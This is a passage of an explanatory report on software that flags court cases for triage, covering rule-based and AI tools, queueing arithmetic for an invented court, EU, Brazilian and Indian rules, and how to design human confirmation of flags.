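# Human confirmation and reason codes for automated triage flags in courts

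## What triage flags do in a court

Courts receive more cases than they can hear at once, so someone has to decide which go first and how much of a judge's time each gets. Clerks, registrars and judges have traditionally done this by hand, but in some courts software now does part of it. The software examines cases as they arrive or change and marks some with a triage flag, which suggests that the court handle the case differently from the default.

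A flag can change a case's routing (the track, list, judge, office or service to which the court sends it) or its timing (when the court reviews, lists or hears it, including its place in a queue). It does not decide who wins, but it can still harm a party, for example if a tenant's hearing falls a week after the eviction. A court may therefore want a confirmation step, in which a named person must accept, change or reject the flag before it takes effect. This person, called the reviewer, may be a clerk, a registrar or a judge.

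### From filing to hearing

A civil case begins when one side files a claim and a clerk accepts it into the court's records. The claimant then serves the claim on the defendant (formally delivers it), and the defendant answers. The two sides exchange evidence, a stage called discovery in American courts, and a trial may follow. In the National Center for State Courts' *Automated Civil Triage and Caseflow Management Requirements* (2015), a specification for court software, the consultant John Matthias writes that fewer than 5% of civil cases end in a trial. Most of the others settle, and in many of the simpler ones the defendant never answers and loses by default.

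Not every case needs all of these steps, so courts can sort cases into tracks. A track is a set of procedures and deadlines for cases that need roughly the same amount of work. A claim for an unpaid credit card bill can go on a short track, with an early hearing and little exchange of evidence, while a claim over a badly built tower block goes on a long one, with experts and several hearings before trial. American courts call this differentiated case management. Staff screen each case early and assign it to a track, and the court issues a scheduling order with target dates for each step towards trial.

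A hearing list matches cases to dates, courtrooms and judges. In the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, a national procedure for building the list took effect on 1 October 2026. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026), a judge assigns each case a priority tier at its first substantive hearing, based on how delay would affect the people involved and the fairness of the proceedings. The trial then gets either a fixed date or a flexible one, which means it will start within a short window. Officials finalise the list in stages set out in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Listing Officers and HMCTS Staff* (2026). They produce an advance list four weeks before the trial week, meet in the third week before it to check which trials are likely to go ahead, produce a firm list two weeks before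 it, and settle each daily list the afternoon before. They may schedule more than one case for the same slot because some cases will end early or not be ready. The list therefore relies partly on forecasts, which much of the new software is designed to make.

Software can raise a flag at almost any point on this path. At the filing desk, the earliest point, a program can flag a missing signature, fee or required attachment, and that flag can keep the filing out of the record until somebody fixes the problem. Once the case is in the record, the program may find signs of urgency, such as an eviction date or a child at risk, and suggest an earlier hearing. If it finds signs of complexity, such as many parties, expert evidence or a large sum, it may suggest a longer track or a more specialised judge. Close to trial, it can flag a case as ready when the evidence and witnesses are in place, so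 that the case can take a slot that another has given up. A program can also identify related claims, such as forty about the same cancelled flight, and suggest that one judge hear them together.

Mistakes have different consequences at each of these points. A false urgency flag delays someone else's case, and a false readiness flag means witnesses come to a trial that cannot start.

### The logic of automated triage

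Matthias's 2015 specification is a good introduction because it needs no AI in today's sense, so every step is visible. He complained that courts' case management systems, the databases that hold each case's documents, dates and status, could report on delay after the fact but mostly could not help staff prevent it.

The system acts when a party files something, a judge signs an order, or a deadline passes and nothing has happened. It looks up the event in a table of decision rules. Each row links an event to a new status for the case and, sometimes, to a change in the process the case will follow. The two processes are an expedited one for routine disputes and a full adversary one for the rest.

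For example, a claimant might file a contract claim for $80,000 in a court with a threshold of $50,000. (Matthias uses that threshold as an illustration and leaves the real value to each court.) The claimant gives the type of case on a cover sheet, and a claim of this type starts in the expedited process. Because the amount exceeds the threshold, the system then proposes the full adversary process. It sends the proposal to a member of staff or a judge, on the principle that a court should use no more legal expertise than a decision needs. The automated process stops until that person acts. The system then notifies the parties and waits for the next event. A demand for a jury, or an arbitration whose result one side contests, starts the same steps again, and a case can move to the other process and back more than once.

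Some events need review by several people. Suppose 91 days pass after the court issues a summons, and the court has no proof that the defendant received it. The system queues the case for dismissal and drafts the order. Matthias sends this flag, which can end the case, up to a judge. A clerk first confirms that nobody served the summons, a case manager or staff lawyer then reviews the draft, and the judge decides whether to dismiss the case or allow more time.

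He is less clear about when a person reviews the change. In his summary of the method, staff or a judge review the proposed change and decide on it before the system notifies the parties. In his six-step account, the system applies the rule's result to the case first and a case manager reviews it afterwards, so if she is busy or inattentive, the case stays where the software put it. A court that followed the specification could build either version and truthfully describe it as human review.

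Matthias aims to cover only 80% of situations and excludes complex litigation with many parties, to keep the number of rules manageable.

### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

The $50,000 threshold is a fixed rule written in advance, and anyone can check its flags by looking at one box on one form. In *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), the National Center for State Courts classes software that carries out such rules in sequence as robotic process automation, and it does not count traditional robotic process automation as AI. A rule can use only the information that the form captures. If a tenant leaves the eviction date box empty and gives the date in a letter instead, the rule will miss it.

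To build a statistical model, engineers feed a program the records of past cases instead of writing a rule, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit those records reasonably well. The Center calls this method machine learning. Such a model might estimate a trial's length from the charges and the number of defendants and witnesses, or score each new case for urgency. The court then chooses the score at which a flag appears. A model can combine dozens of weak signs that no rule-maker would have thought to write down, but it can also repeat the habits of the court that supplied the records. If clerks used to overlook urgent cases from people without lawyers, a model that learns from the clerks' decisions will tend to overlook them too.

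A large language model processes the text of the documents, so it could find the eviction date on the third page of the tenant's letter. It could also report a date that appears nowhere in the letter. Microsoft Copilot made this sort of error for a British police force when it invented a football match. The match went into a police report, and a review found that the error had helped the police justify a ban on visiting fans, according to LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts*.

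A reviewer can check a rule's flag against the form in seconds. She can check a language model's flag by opening the passage behind it, if the software shows her which passage that is. A statistical score is harder to check because it may rest on many small factors, none of them decisive, so she has to judge the case afresh with the score in front of her. Many products mix these types, so a court that buys one needs to know which part of it raises which flag.

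### Systems in use and on trial

The Texas courts use a mixture of this kind to find defective filings. Electronic filings were arriving faster than clerks could accept them, so the courts brought in software from CSI, now owned by Tyler Technologies, to check whether each filing meets the minimum standards for acceptance. The flag can affect whether and when a document enters the record, but it does not determine a track or a hearing date. The clerk's staff act on the flag by reviewing the software's decision, instead of checking the whole filing themselves as they used to.

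Casey Kennedy, the Texas courts' director of information services, told the National Center for State Courts that the model got about 60% of its decisions right when it was installed. The courts began with a single type of case. Staff reviewed the decisions and sent back corrections, and the software improved as it learned from each clerk's office. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* puts the accuracy now at almost 95%, higher than that of the staff. This is encouraging, but it is the courts' own account, and it doesn't give the staff's accuracy or break down the errors. The type of error matters because wrongly refusing a filing might make a party miss a deadline, while wrongly accepting one is a nuisance to the clerk.

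In Texas, the software at first ran through the weekend, and staff came in on Monday to two and a half days' worth of filings to review. They felt permanently behind, and the courts now run it only during business hours. Staff also spent less and less time on review as the software improved. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether this was a sensible use of their time or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

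Nevada has built a system that flags people's conduct during a case. In a guardianship, a court appoints someone to look after a person who cannot manage alone, and the guardian has to account for the person's money. Some Nevada courts had been tracking these cases on sticky notes, and many staff lacked the time or training to audit the accounts. The state's new portal takes in bank account data, checks guardians' reports for signs of fraud and alerts the court. The National Center for State Courts gave October 2025 as the launch date. An alert can change how soon a court looks into a guardian's accounts, but the court still decides whether there was fraud.

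The Crown Court in England and Wales has more at stake in timing than either. Its backlog passed 80,000 cases early in 2026, more than double the 2019 figure, and LBC reported that 2,600 trials had no date before 2028. In February 2026, UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a ministerial statement, announced pilots at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts of a tool to give listing officers fuller information about how long cases are likely to take. This is apparently the assistant that the New Law Journal calls J-AI. It adapts technology from the National Health Service and will go to courts nationally if the pilot succeeds. In June, the UK Government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* described a tool that judges were planning to use to find cases ready for trial and to group similar hearings. Ministers did not make clear in either announcement whether the two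 tools are the same product.

Grouping already has a planned use in "Blitz Courts", which the February statement backs. In these, a court lists many similar cases together over a short period, at the judges' discretion. The plan for London was to start with assaults on emergency workers, then move to offences such as drug possession and commercial burglary. A grouping flag could bring a case forward by months only because it resembles others.

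By themselves, these flags should change very little. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells listing officers that the priority tier is a judge's decision. If the tier is missing, they must ask a judge rather than choose the most likely tier. They cannot move a trial administratively to make room for a more urgent case, or change a judge's confirmed estimate of trial length merely because it does not fit the diary. So when the software suggests that a three-day trial will take five, their job is to raise the matter. A readiness flag would most naturally go to the meeting in the third week before trial, where staff review whether cases are likely to go ahead. If the flag calls a fixed date into question, the Resident Judge, who is responsible for listing at that court, has to consider it.

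The Ministry of Justice has stressed that AI will play no part in judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* of 9 June 2026. But listing is itself a judicial function in the Crown Court. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, has said that new tools could flag trials at risk of overrunning or not going ahead and, in the longer term, identify other cases that are a priority for listing, the Law Gazette reported. She added that judges would still make listing decisions. A tool that picks out priority cases plays some part in a judicial decision even if a judge always makes the final decision. How large a part depends on what the judge does with the suggestion.

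The judiciary has since addressed this in general terms. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, commits the judiciary to AI that supports but does not replace judicial decisions. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes a further requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output "used in judicial work". It is unclear whether that phrase covers an estimate of trial length shown to a listing officer, who is not a judge but works under one on a task that the judiciary regards as its own.

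### An invented court

None of these courts has published the figures needed to show how flags affect a queue, so this section uses an invented court as an example. The court receives 24,000 filings a year, or 100 on each of its 240 working days. It hears cases in the order they arrive, and each one waits 45 days for a hearing. Of the 24,000 cases, 5% (1,200) are urgent, meaning that a judge who read the whole file would move them ahead of the others.

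The court now installs software that flags cases as urgent. Over a year, the software flags 2,400 cases, of which 960 are urgent, and misses another 240 urgent cases.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 960 | 1,440 | 2,400 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 21,360 | 21,600 |
| Total | 1,200 | 22,800 | 24,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserve the flag. Here it is 960 ÷ 2,400, or 40%. Recall is the share of deserving cases that the software flags, which is 960 ÷ 1,200, or 80%. On an average day the reviewer gets ten flags, and at this precision six of them are wrong. Recall matters to a person with an urgent case, who has four chances in five of getting a flag.

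The software's precision of 40% is eight times what random selection would achieve. Urgent cases are rare, so a clerk who picked 2,400 files at random would find only about 120 urgent ones, a precision of 5%. The court could usually raise the software's precision by requiring stronger signs of urgency before a flag appears, but it would then miss more of the urgent cases.

Overall accuracy, the measure that the Texas courts report, is a bad way to judge flags for rare cases. The invented court's software is right about 960 urgent cases and 21,360 ordinary ones, a total of 22,320 out of 24,000, or 93%. A program that never flagged anything would score 95%, because it would be right about all 22,800 ordinary cases, even though it would miss all 1,200 urgent ones.

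Flags also move people who never receive one. Suppose that the court hears every flagged case after 5 days and checks none of the flags. It still hears the same number of cases a day, and if hearings take equally long the average wait across all cases stays at 45 days, because the court is doing the same work in a different order. The time that the flagged cases save has to come from the rest:

(24,000 × 45 − 2,400 × 5) ÷ 21,600 ≈ 49.4 days

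Everyone without a flag waits more than four days longer than before. If a reviewer caught all 1,440 false flags and let only the 960 urgent cases through, the others would wait about 46.7 days by the same calculation. Most of the extra delay comes from flags a careful person would have rejected.

The 240 urgent cases that the software missed are in the slower queue. They would have waited 45 days without the software, but now they wait 49.4 days. A perfect reviewer would reduce that to 46.7 days, but she could not help them further because she sees only flagged cases. They make up about one in ninety of the unflagged cases, and nobody at the court has a particular reason to open those files early.

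## Deciding which flags need a person's confirmation

Most courts will want staff to confirm some automated flags but not all of them, so they need a way to decide which flags can take effect without confirmation. If staff had to confirm every flag, they would spend much of the day on routine ones, such as missing fees. Without any confirmation, software would reorder hearing lists with nobody checking the changes.

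The best guide to whether a flag needs a person's confirmation is the harm it can do if it is wrong. The type of software matters less, because a simple rule that leads to the dismissal of a case can do more damage than a complex model that suggests a courtroom. Courts can easily underestimate the harm because much of it falls on people who never receive a flag.

### How one case's gain delays the others

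The five-day wait for flagged cases in the invented court was an assumption. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can replace it with an estimate. The estimate depends on the court's load, written ρ (rho), which is the share of available hearing time that cases use (0.9 means 90%).

The standard formulas assume a single queue, random arrivals and hearings of equal length. The court hears flagged cases first, takes cases within each group in order of arrival, and never interrupts a hearing. Without flags, the average wait is R ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the load and R is the average time a new case waits for the hearing in progress to finish. A wait of 45 days and a load of 0.9 give an R of 4.5 days.

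Flagged cases are 10% of the total, so they account for a load of 0.09. The two groups then wait:

Flagged: 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.09) ≈ 4.9 days

Not flagged: 4.5 ÷ ((1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 49.5 days

A flagged case waits only for the hearing in progress and any flagged cases ahead of it. An unflagged case waits for everything ahead of it and for flagged cases that arrive later and overtake it. If a reviewer confirms only the 960 truly urgent cases, 4% of the total, the load from flagged cases falls to 0.036. Those cases then wait about 4.7 days and the rest about 46.7 days.

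The cost to everyone else rises quickly if the court flags more freely:

| Share of cases moved ahead | Their average wait | Average wait for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.7 days | 46.7 days |
| 10% | 4.9 days | 49.5 days |
| 25% | 5.8 days | 58.1 days |
| 50% | 8.2 days | 81.8 days |

The formulas fit a real court only loosely. If all hearings are the same length, an R of 4.5 days implies that each lasts ten days, but the invented court hears 100 cases a day. With a tenth of its time to spare, that court would have almost no queue if the assumptions held. Real queues come from old backlogs, adjournments, notice periods and shortages of judges, none of which the formulas include. The 45 days is therefore an input here, and the formulas only divide it between the two groups.

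The figure for unflagged cases is still fairly reliable because it barely depends on the details of the queue. The average wait across all cases stays at 45 days, so even if the court heard the flagged 10% the moment they arrived, the others would wait 50 days on average.

This assumes that hearings are equally long. Hearing flagged cases first reduces the average wait if they tend to be short, and raises it if they tend to be long. A court that brought its most complex cases forward would delay the others by more than the table shows.

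One false urgency flag moves a case forward by about 40 days and delays the 21,600 unflagged cases by less than three minutes each on average, which nobody will notice. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects a flag, one person waits about six weeks longer. A reviewer who looks at one file at a time therefore has good reason to accept a flag whenever she is in doubt, although the 1,440 false flags together delay the unflagged cases by almost three days each. Somebody at the court has to look at the total, because it isn't visible from a single file.

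### The visa streaming tool

Court officials may reply that a delay of a few days is administrative, and that triage decides nothing because a person still decides every case. The British Home Office made the same argument about its visa streaming tool, which from 2015 rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by the applicant's nationality. Red applications received closer scrutiny and usually took longer. The Home Office said that the tool only allocated work and that an official decided each application.

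The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court in 2020 with help from Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that its ratings affected officials' decisions. An official who opens a file marked red expects to find problems and looks harder for them. The tool could also reinforce its own ratings, because earlier refusals counted towards a nationality's risk. If officials refused more applicants from one country, later applicants from there were more likely to be rated red, and officials might then refuse more of them.

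In August 2020, before a judge could rule, the Home Office stopped using the tool and promised to redesign it, without accepting the allegations. So there is no finding that the ratings changed the outcome of any application. A higher refusal rate for red applications would not prove that they did, because some of those applications may have been weaker. To find out, the Home Office would have had to give officials similar applications with different ratings and compare their decisions.

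Still, the case is enough to cast doubt on the claim that triage decides nothing. That claim is true only if the decision-maker treats a case the same way however it is flagged, and if delay doesn't change the result. An urgency flag meets the first condition fairly well because it implies little about who should win. A fraud alert on a guardian's accounts does worse, because the judge may read the suspicion before she sees the accounts. The second condition fails for the tenant whose hearing comes a week after her eviction, because the delay has decided most of what mattered to her, even if the judge has never seen the flag.

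### A procedure for sorting flags

A court should sort its flags by type before it switches the software on. A sensible group would include a judge, someone who runs the hearing lists and someone who knows how people without lawyers deal with the court. For each type of flag, they first write down what will happen if the reviewer accepts it and if she rejects it, and what the court would do without the software.

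The group then asks what the flag changes. Some flags, such as those used only for a monthly count of cases that look complex, change nothing in an individual case. Others change a case's routing or timing. The group should trace all the effects of such a change, because a step that looks small can have a large effect later. For instance, if the software marks a claim as complex, the court may move it to a longer track, where both sides have to pay for experts and exchange more evidence. The group should also ask whether the judge who hears the case will see the flag.

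The decision also depends on who gains and who loses from a flag. A complexity flag mainly affects the parties to the case, but an urgency flag affects the whole queue. A readiness flag affects even more people, including witnesses and the parties whose case loses the slot. Looking only at the typical party can also hide the effect on a vulnerable one. A lawyer can correct a defective filing in ten minutes, but a person who reads the court's language poorly may not understand that anything is wrong.

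The group should then work out how the court could undo a mistake. A power to correct it helps only if somebody notices the mistake, the person harmed can reach somebody able to fix it, and the correction comes in time. A claim on the wrong track can usually be moved back, at some cost. A missed hearing slot is lost, although the court can find another. If a child stays in a dangerous home because the court heard the case too late, no later order can undo what happened in the meantime.

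Finally, they ask whether the flag affects a right or a deadline. The most dangerous example is a flag that looks routine, such as one for a missing fee. In one court, the system sends the claimant a reminder and the filing keeps its original date. In another, the same flag keeps the filing out of the record until she pays. If the limitation period (the legal time limit for bringing the claim) ends that night, she may lose the claim. Both courts use the same software with the same accuracy, but only the second needs a person to confirm the flag before it takes effect.

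In *Beyond Efficiency*, Yogesh D. (2026) raises a similar worry about India, where registry officials now check new filings for defects by hand. He warns that automated checks may be too rigid and may delay case registration. A program that compares filings with a list of requirements may flag a document that has the wrong title but the right contents, which an official could recognize and let through.

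The group gives the flag the level of its most serious answer. It shouldn't average the answers, because a flag that is usually harmless may still end somebody's case. For example, dismissal for lack of service, which Matthias leaves to a judge, would be right in many cases and may cause little harm where the claimant has lost interest, but it still ends the case.

A court could also let a clerk accept an urgency flag but require a judge to reject it. In an eviction case, accepting a false flag makes the other cases wait a few minutes longer, while rejecting a true one may mean the tenant loses her home. But this rule would make accepting flags the easier option, and the earlier figures show how other cases are affected when too many move ahead. The court would need to limit the rule to cases where a late hearing could do serious harm.

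The group has to repeat the exercise whenever the court uses a flag for something new. A readiness score may begin as a note for the listing meeting. If officers later start to release trial slots based on it, the flag has moved up a level, even though the software hasn't changed.

### The European Union's rules

A court in the European Union must also classify its software under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The preamble excludes systems used for purely ancillary administrative tasks that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

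Triage sits near this boundary. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give examples on both sides of it. The guidelines are not binding, and the part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

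The European Commission's examples of ancillary software include software that assigns cases to judges by specialism, workload and holidays, and software that checks whether a party has paid the court fee. The Commission could change its view of the assignment software if it also assessed whether the court has jurisdiction, or whether one judge or a panel should hear the case. So a complexity flag that only suggests a specialist judge is probably outside the high-risk class, but one that suggests a panel may be inside it.

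Software that labels a new claim as, say, a contract or inheritance case falls within point 8(a) in principle, but the Commission would exempt it under Article 6(3) of the Act, which covers narrow procedural tasks and preparatory ones. The exemption does not apply if the software also recommends whether the claim is admissible (fit for the court to consider), unless it makes only technical checks. Later review by court staff does not restore the exemption.

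Grouping similar claims can also count as preparatory. A program that only finds the forty claims about one cancelled flight could be exempt. If it also looked up earlier decisions and drafted text for the judgment, the Commission would assess the system as a whole and treat it as high-risk.

A court shouldn't assume that its urgency flags are exempt, because none of the examples is an urgency flag and there are arguments both ways. Such a flag sets only the order in which judges hear cases, which looks like an administrative task. But to raise the flag, the software has to find facts in the tenant's letter and assess how serious they are, and an earlier hearing affects the administration of justice in her case. If the software scores personal characteristics, such as her health or past conduct, it may also be profiling her, and ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification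 of high-risk AI systems* notes that a system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

Adding a confirmation step does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Human involvement is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk.

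Those duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The new date for the systems in Annex III, including those for the administration of justice, is 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because legislators chose a fixed date instead of tying it to the publication of technical standards. Most high-risk systems already in use by then will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without a redesign, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

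Data protection law already applies, and its requirements depend on how people use a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that provides safeguards.

The Court of Justice considered this article in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighed the information behind her score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person.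 According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the woman, and the bank couldn't have explained it.

The judgment was about private contracts, so it does not settle how Article 22 applies to a listing office. Criminal cases come under a separate directive. For Article 22 to apply, a place in the queue would also have to affect the person about as seriously as a legal decision does. A hearing held after an eviction would probably qualify, while a four-day delay probably would not. The judgment's reasoning still matters to any court that relies on a confirmation step. If a listing officer accepts almost every flag without looking further, the court will struggle to show that she, rather than the software, set the date.

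### Brazil and India

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's court administration, gives human supervision a different role. Its Resolution 615 of March 2025 sorts court software by risk. Tools that classify and group cases, or otherwise support case management, are low-risk as long as a responsible person supervises them. Tools that weigh evidence or draw conclusions about how the law applies to the facts are high-risk. Courts may not use a system that prevents people from reviewing its results or leaves them wholly dependent on those results.

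Human supervision helps to keep a triage tool in the low-risk category in Brazil, but doesn't affect its category in the European Union. The Brazilian approach gives courts a reason to keep a person involved. Its weakness is that supervision can mean less than confirmation. A manager who reads a weekly report on the software is arguably supervising it, even if no one has looked at the flag on any particular case.

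The Supreme Court of India (2026) addresses the difference in its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, published for comment in June 2026. The draft classes listing and scheduling cases, and checking filings for defects, as administrative functions. Regulation 19 allows courts to use AI to find defects in new filings, schedule hearings and set priorities among pending cases, but they need written approval first, and nominated officers must supervise and verify the work. Regulation 40 gives the officer in charge full discretion to accept, modify or reject the software's recommendations, which comes close to a confirmation step.

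The draft's general rule is that every AI output is advisory and that people must take reasonable care to verify it before they use it. An officer may skip this if she records her reasons in writing. Regulation 8(3) makes a large exception for tools that do only administrative work. An office called the AI Secretariat may certify that such a tool has "established reliability", and all its outputs then count as verified, so nobody has to check them in advance. Because the draft treats listing as administrative, a tool that ranks cases by priority could qualify.

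The draft does not define "established reliability", and a poor definition would do a lot of damage. The invented court's software is right about 93% of all cases, but six in ten of its urgency flags are wrong. If the Secretariat asked only for overall accuracy, it could certify this software and let all 1,440 false flags take effect without anyone checking them.

Other parts of the draft are stricter. For software that looks for fraud in administrative processes, a person must review every output before anyone acts on it. The Secretariat can give fast-track approval only to tools that do not use parties' personal data, but certification under regulation 8(3) has no such limit. Regulation 12(2) requires human review for uses that carry a higher risk to personal liberty or to any lawful right, so an Indian court would have to decide whether several weeks' delay puts a lawful right at risk.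 If it does, a certified tool would presumably still need a person to review each output, though the draft does not make clear which provision prevails.

Regulation 20 could rule out some flags altogether. It bans AI that predicts the future conduct of parties or witnesses, and no authority may relax the ban. A readiness flag based on the chance that a witness will fail to appear looks like a prohibited prediction, even if a judge confirms it, while one based on whether the witness statements are in the file looks permissible.

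None of this is in force yet. The comment period ended on 15 July 2026. Each High Court's Chief Justice will choose when the rules start to apply there, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. The Chief Justice of India still called them a draft on 1 October, in a speech reported in ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). On 28 November, former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud was still suggesting changes before the court finalised the rules, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. The draft also includes duties to keep a register of AI tools, audit them and tell parties when AI materially assists in managing their case.

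### Confirming every flag or exempting some

Indian courts already differ in how much AI output they check. According to Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts*, the Kerala High Court requires a person to countersign every AI output, while the Gujarat High Court uses software to predict how its docket will develop and to help route cases to alternative dispute resolution.

Kerala's approach has no exceptions, so staff can remember it easily and don't have to argue about which flags need confirmation. It also protects the court from its own mistakes in sorting flags. If the group that sorts them forgets about limitation periods, a clerk who confirms each defect flag may still notice that a period is about to expire.

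The main drawback of requiring confirmation for every flag is that it can weaken the check on the flags that need it most, because the reviewer has less attention to give them. Suppose the invented court's reviewer has 100 minutes a day for flags. If she confirms only the ten urgency flags, she can spend ten minutes on each, which is enough to read the important documents. If she must also confirm 25 defect flags at two minutes each, she has five minutes for each urgency flag. She may well also have got used to accepting flags by the time she reaches one that matters, after a long run of trivial and mostly correct ones.

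Chandrachud would leave some of this work to machines. He groups listing with transcription, translation and the scrutiny of defects as dull work that takes up judges' time, and he thinks the best use of AI in a court is "the boring one". Listing is tedious, as he says, but errors in it also affect people in other cases, who have no way of knowing they were affected and no recording to check, whereas a transcription error affects only its own case and people can correct it against the recording.

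One argument against human confirmation is that it brings back discretion that software could limit. In India, the Chief Justice has wide control over which judges hear which cases, and critics object that this power lacks checks. Eklavya Dwivedi, a Supreme Court advocate, told Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* that well-designed software could make the process more transparent because it would apply the same criteria to every case. A reviewer who can change or reject any flag may use that discretion to favour lawyers she knows. A court that wants confirmation has to accept this risk and keep a record that would reveal any favouritism.

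Dwivedi also points out that the software can assess only what the parties write, and lawyers present the facts to suit their clients. If certain words reliably produced a hearing within five days, lawyers would soon learn to use them. He suggests that courts make parties pay costs for inaccurate filings. That might deter some people, but the court would impose the penalty only after other cases had lost their places. A reviewer who opens the eviction notice can catch a false claim before the case moves up the queue.

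These arguments favour requiring a person to confirm every flag that can change a case's routing or timing in a way that matters to someone, and allowing exemptions for the rest. Each exemption should cover one type of flag and one action, since the same product may both send reminders and refuse filings. Before exempting a flag, the court should test it on its own cases and count each kind of error separately. It should test again after each update, have staff check a sample of the exempt flags, and let anyone affected ask for a person to review the flag.

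Some exemptions from confirmation can apply to only one outcome. Software could accept complete filings automatically, giving those claimants a quick answer, and send every refusal to a clerk. This works for filings because accepting one has very little effect on other parties, but it does not work for urgency flags because accepting one moves a case ahead of others.

If a court has too few staff to confirm every flag at this level, it should raise the score at which a flag appears, so that the reviewer gets fewer flags and can examine each one properly. The software will then miss more urgent cases, so the court also needs another way for people to ask for an early hearing. Exempting flags from confirmation would be worse, because it would let false flags through and make the missed cases wait even longer.

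Flags that arrive outside working hours need separate treatment. If the software finds on Friday evening that a tenant faces eviction on Saturday, confirmation on Monday is too late. The court could let an unconfirmed flag only alert a duty judge, without changing anyone's place in the queue. The judge could then act that night if the documents support the flag.

The table below sorts these judgments into four levels. A flag belongs at the highest level that fits any of its effects. A court can move a flag up, but should record its reasons before moving it down.

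| Level | What a wrong flag could do | Examples | What has to happen before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Change nothing in any individual case | A monthly count of complex cases | No confirmation |
| Low | Cause a small inconvenience that staff can easily correct, with no loss of a date or a place in the queue | A reminder about a missing fee that leaves the filing date unchanged; a label used only for searching | The court may exempt the type of flag after testing it; staff check a sample |
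| Medium | Change the routing or timing of a case, or delay other cases, in a way the court can correct before serious harm follows | An urgency flag that moves a case up the queue; a move to a longer track; a group of similar claims sent to one judge; a readiness flag | A named clerk or registrar confirms each flag, or a judge where the law makes the decision judicial |
| High | Affect a right, a deadline, or someone's liberty, home or safety; cause harm the court cannot undo; or suggest how the case should end | Refusal of a filing close to a time limit; dismissal for lack of service; a recommendation on admissibility; rejection of an urgency flag in an eviction or child protection case | A judge, or an official with the legal power to decide, reads the relevant documents and confirms or rejects the flag |

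## Designing the confirmation step

Once a court knows which flags need a person's confirmation, it has to decide who confirms them, what that person sees, what she can do and how long she has. It also has to decide what happens to the case if she does nothing. This last choice is easy to overlook, but the software will still process an unanswered flag in some way, even if the court hasn't chosen how.

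### Who reviews

A useful way to decide who should confirm a flag is to ask who would make the decision if the court had no software. If the law gives a decision to a judge, it stays with the judge even when a flag suggests the answer. In the Crown Court, for example, a flag that suggests a higher priority tier has to go to a judge, while a listing officer can handle one about a trial that may overrun.

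Other courts' rules may say less about where clerical work ends. A decision is probably judicial if it depends on a fact the parties dispute or limits somebody's rights. A clerk can confirm that an eviction notice gives a date nine days away. But if the landlord says he has withdrawn the notice and the tenant denies it, a judge should decide whether the case still needs an early hearing. Registrars, the senior officials who can make procedural orders in some courts, fall between clerks and judges, so the court should list the flags they may decide.

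A court can also have a clerk check the facts and a judge decide, as Matthias does with dismissals. But each may assume that the other has read the file or will read it. Each should have a separate question to answer, and the record should name one person as the reviewer.

The person who confirms a flag needs the authority to reject it in practice as well as on paper. A junior clerk who has to justify every rejection to her manager will soon learn to accept flags. A listing officer whose manager counts empty courtrooms has a similar reason to accept even doubtful readiness flags.

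### How well people catch mistakes

Even a well-chosen person may not notice when the software is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government software. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research suggests people can't.

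Part of the problem is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, as when a clerk accepts a false urgency flag. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software gave no alert. The 240 urgent cases that the software missed in the invented court could lead to errors of omission, which a confirmation step cannot catch. Experts are prone to automation bias too. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

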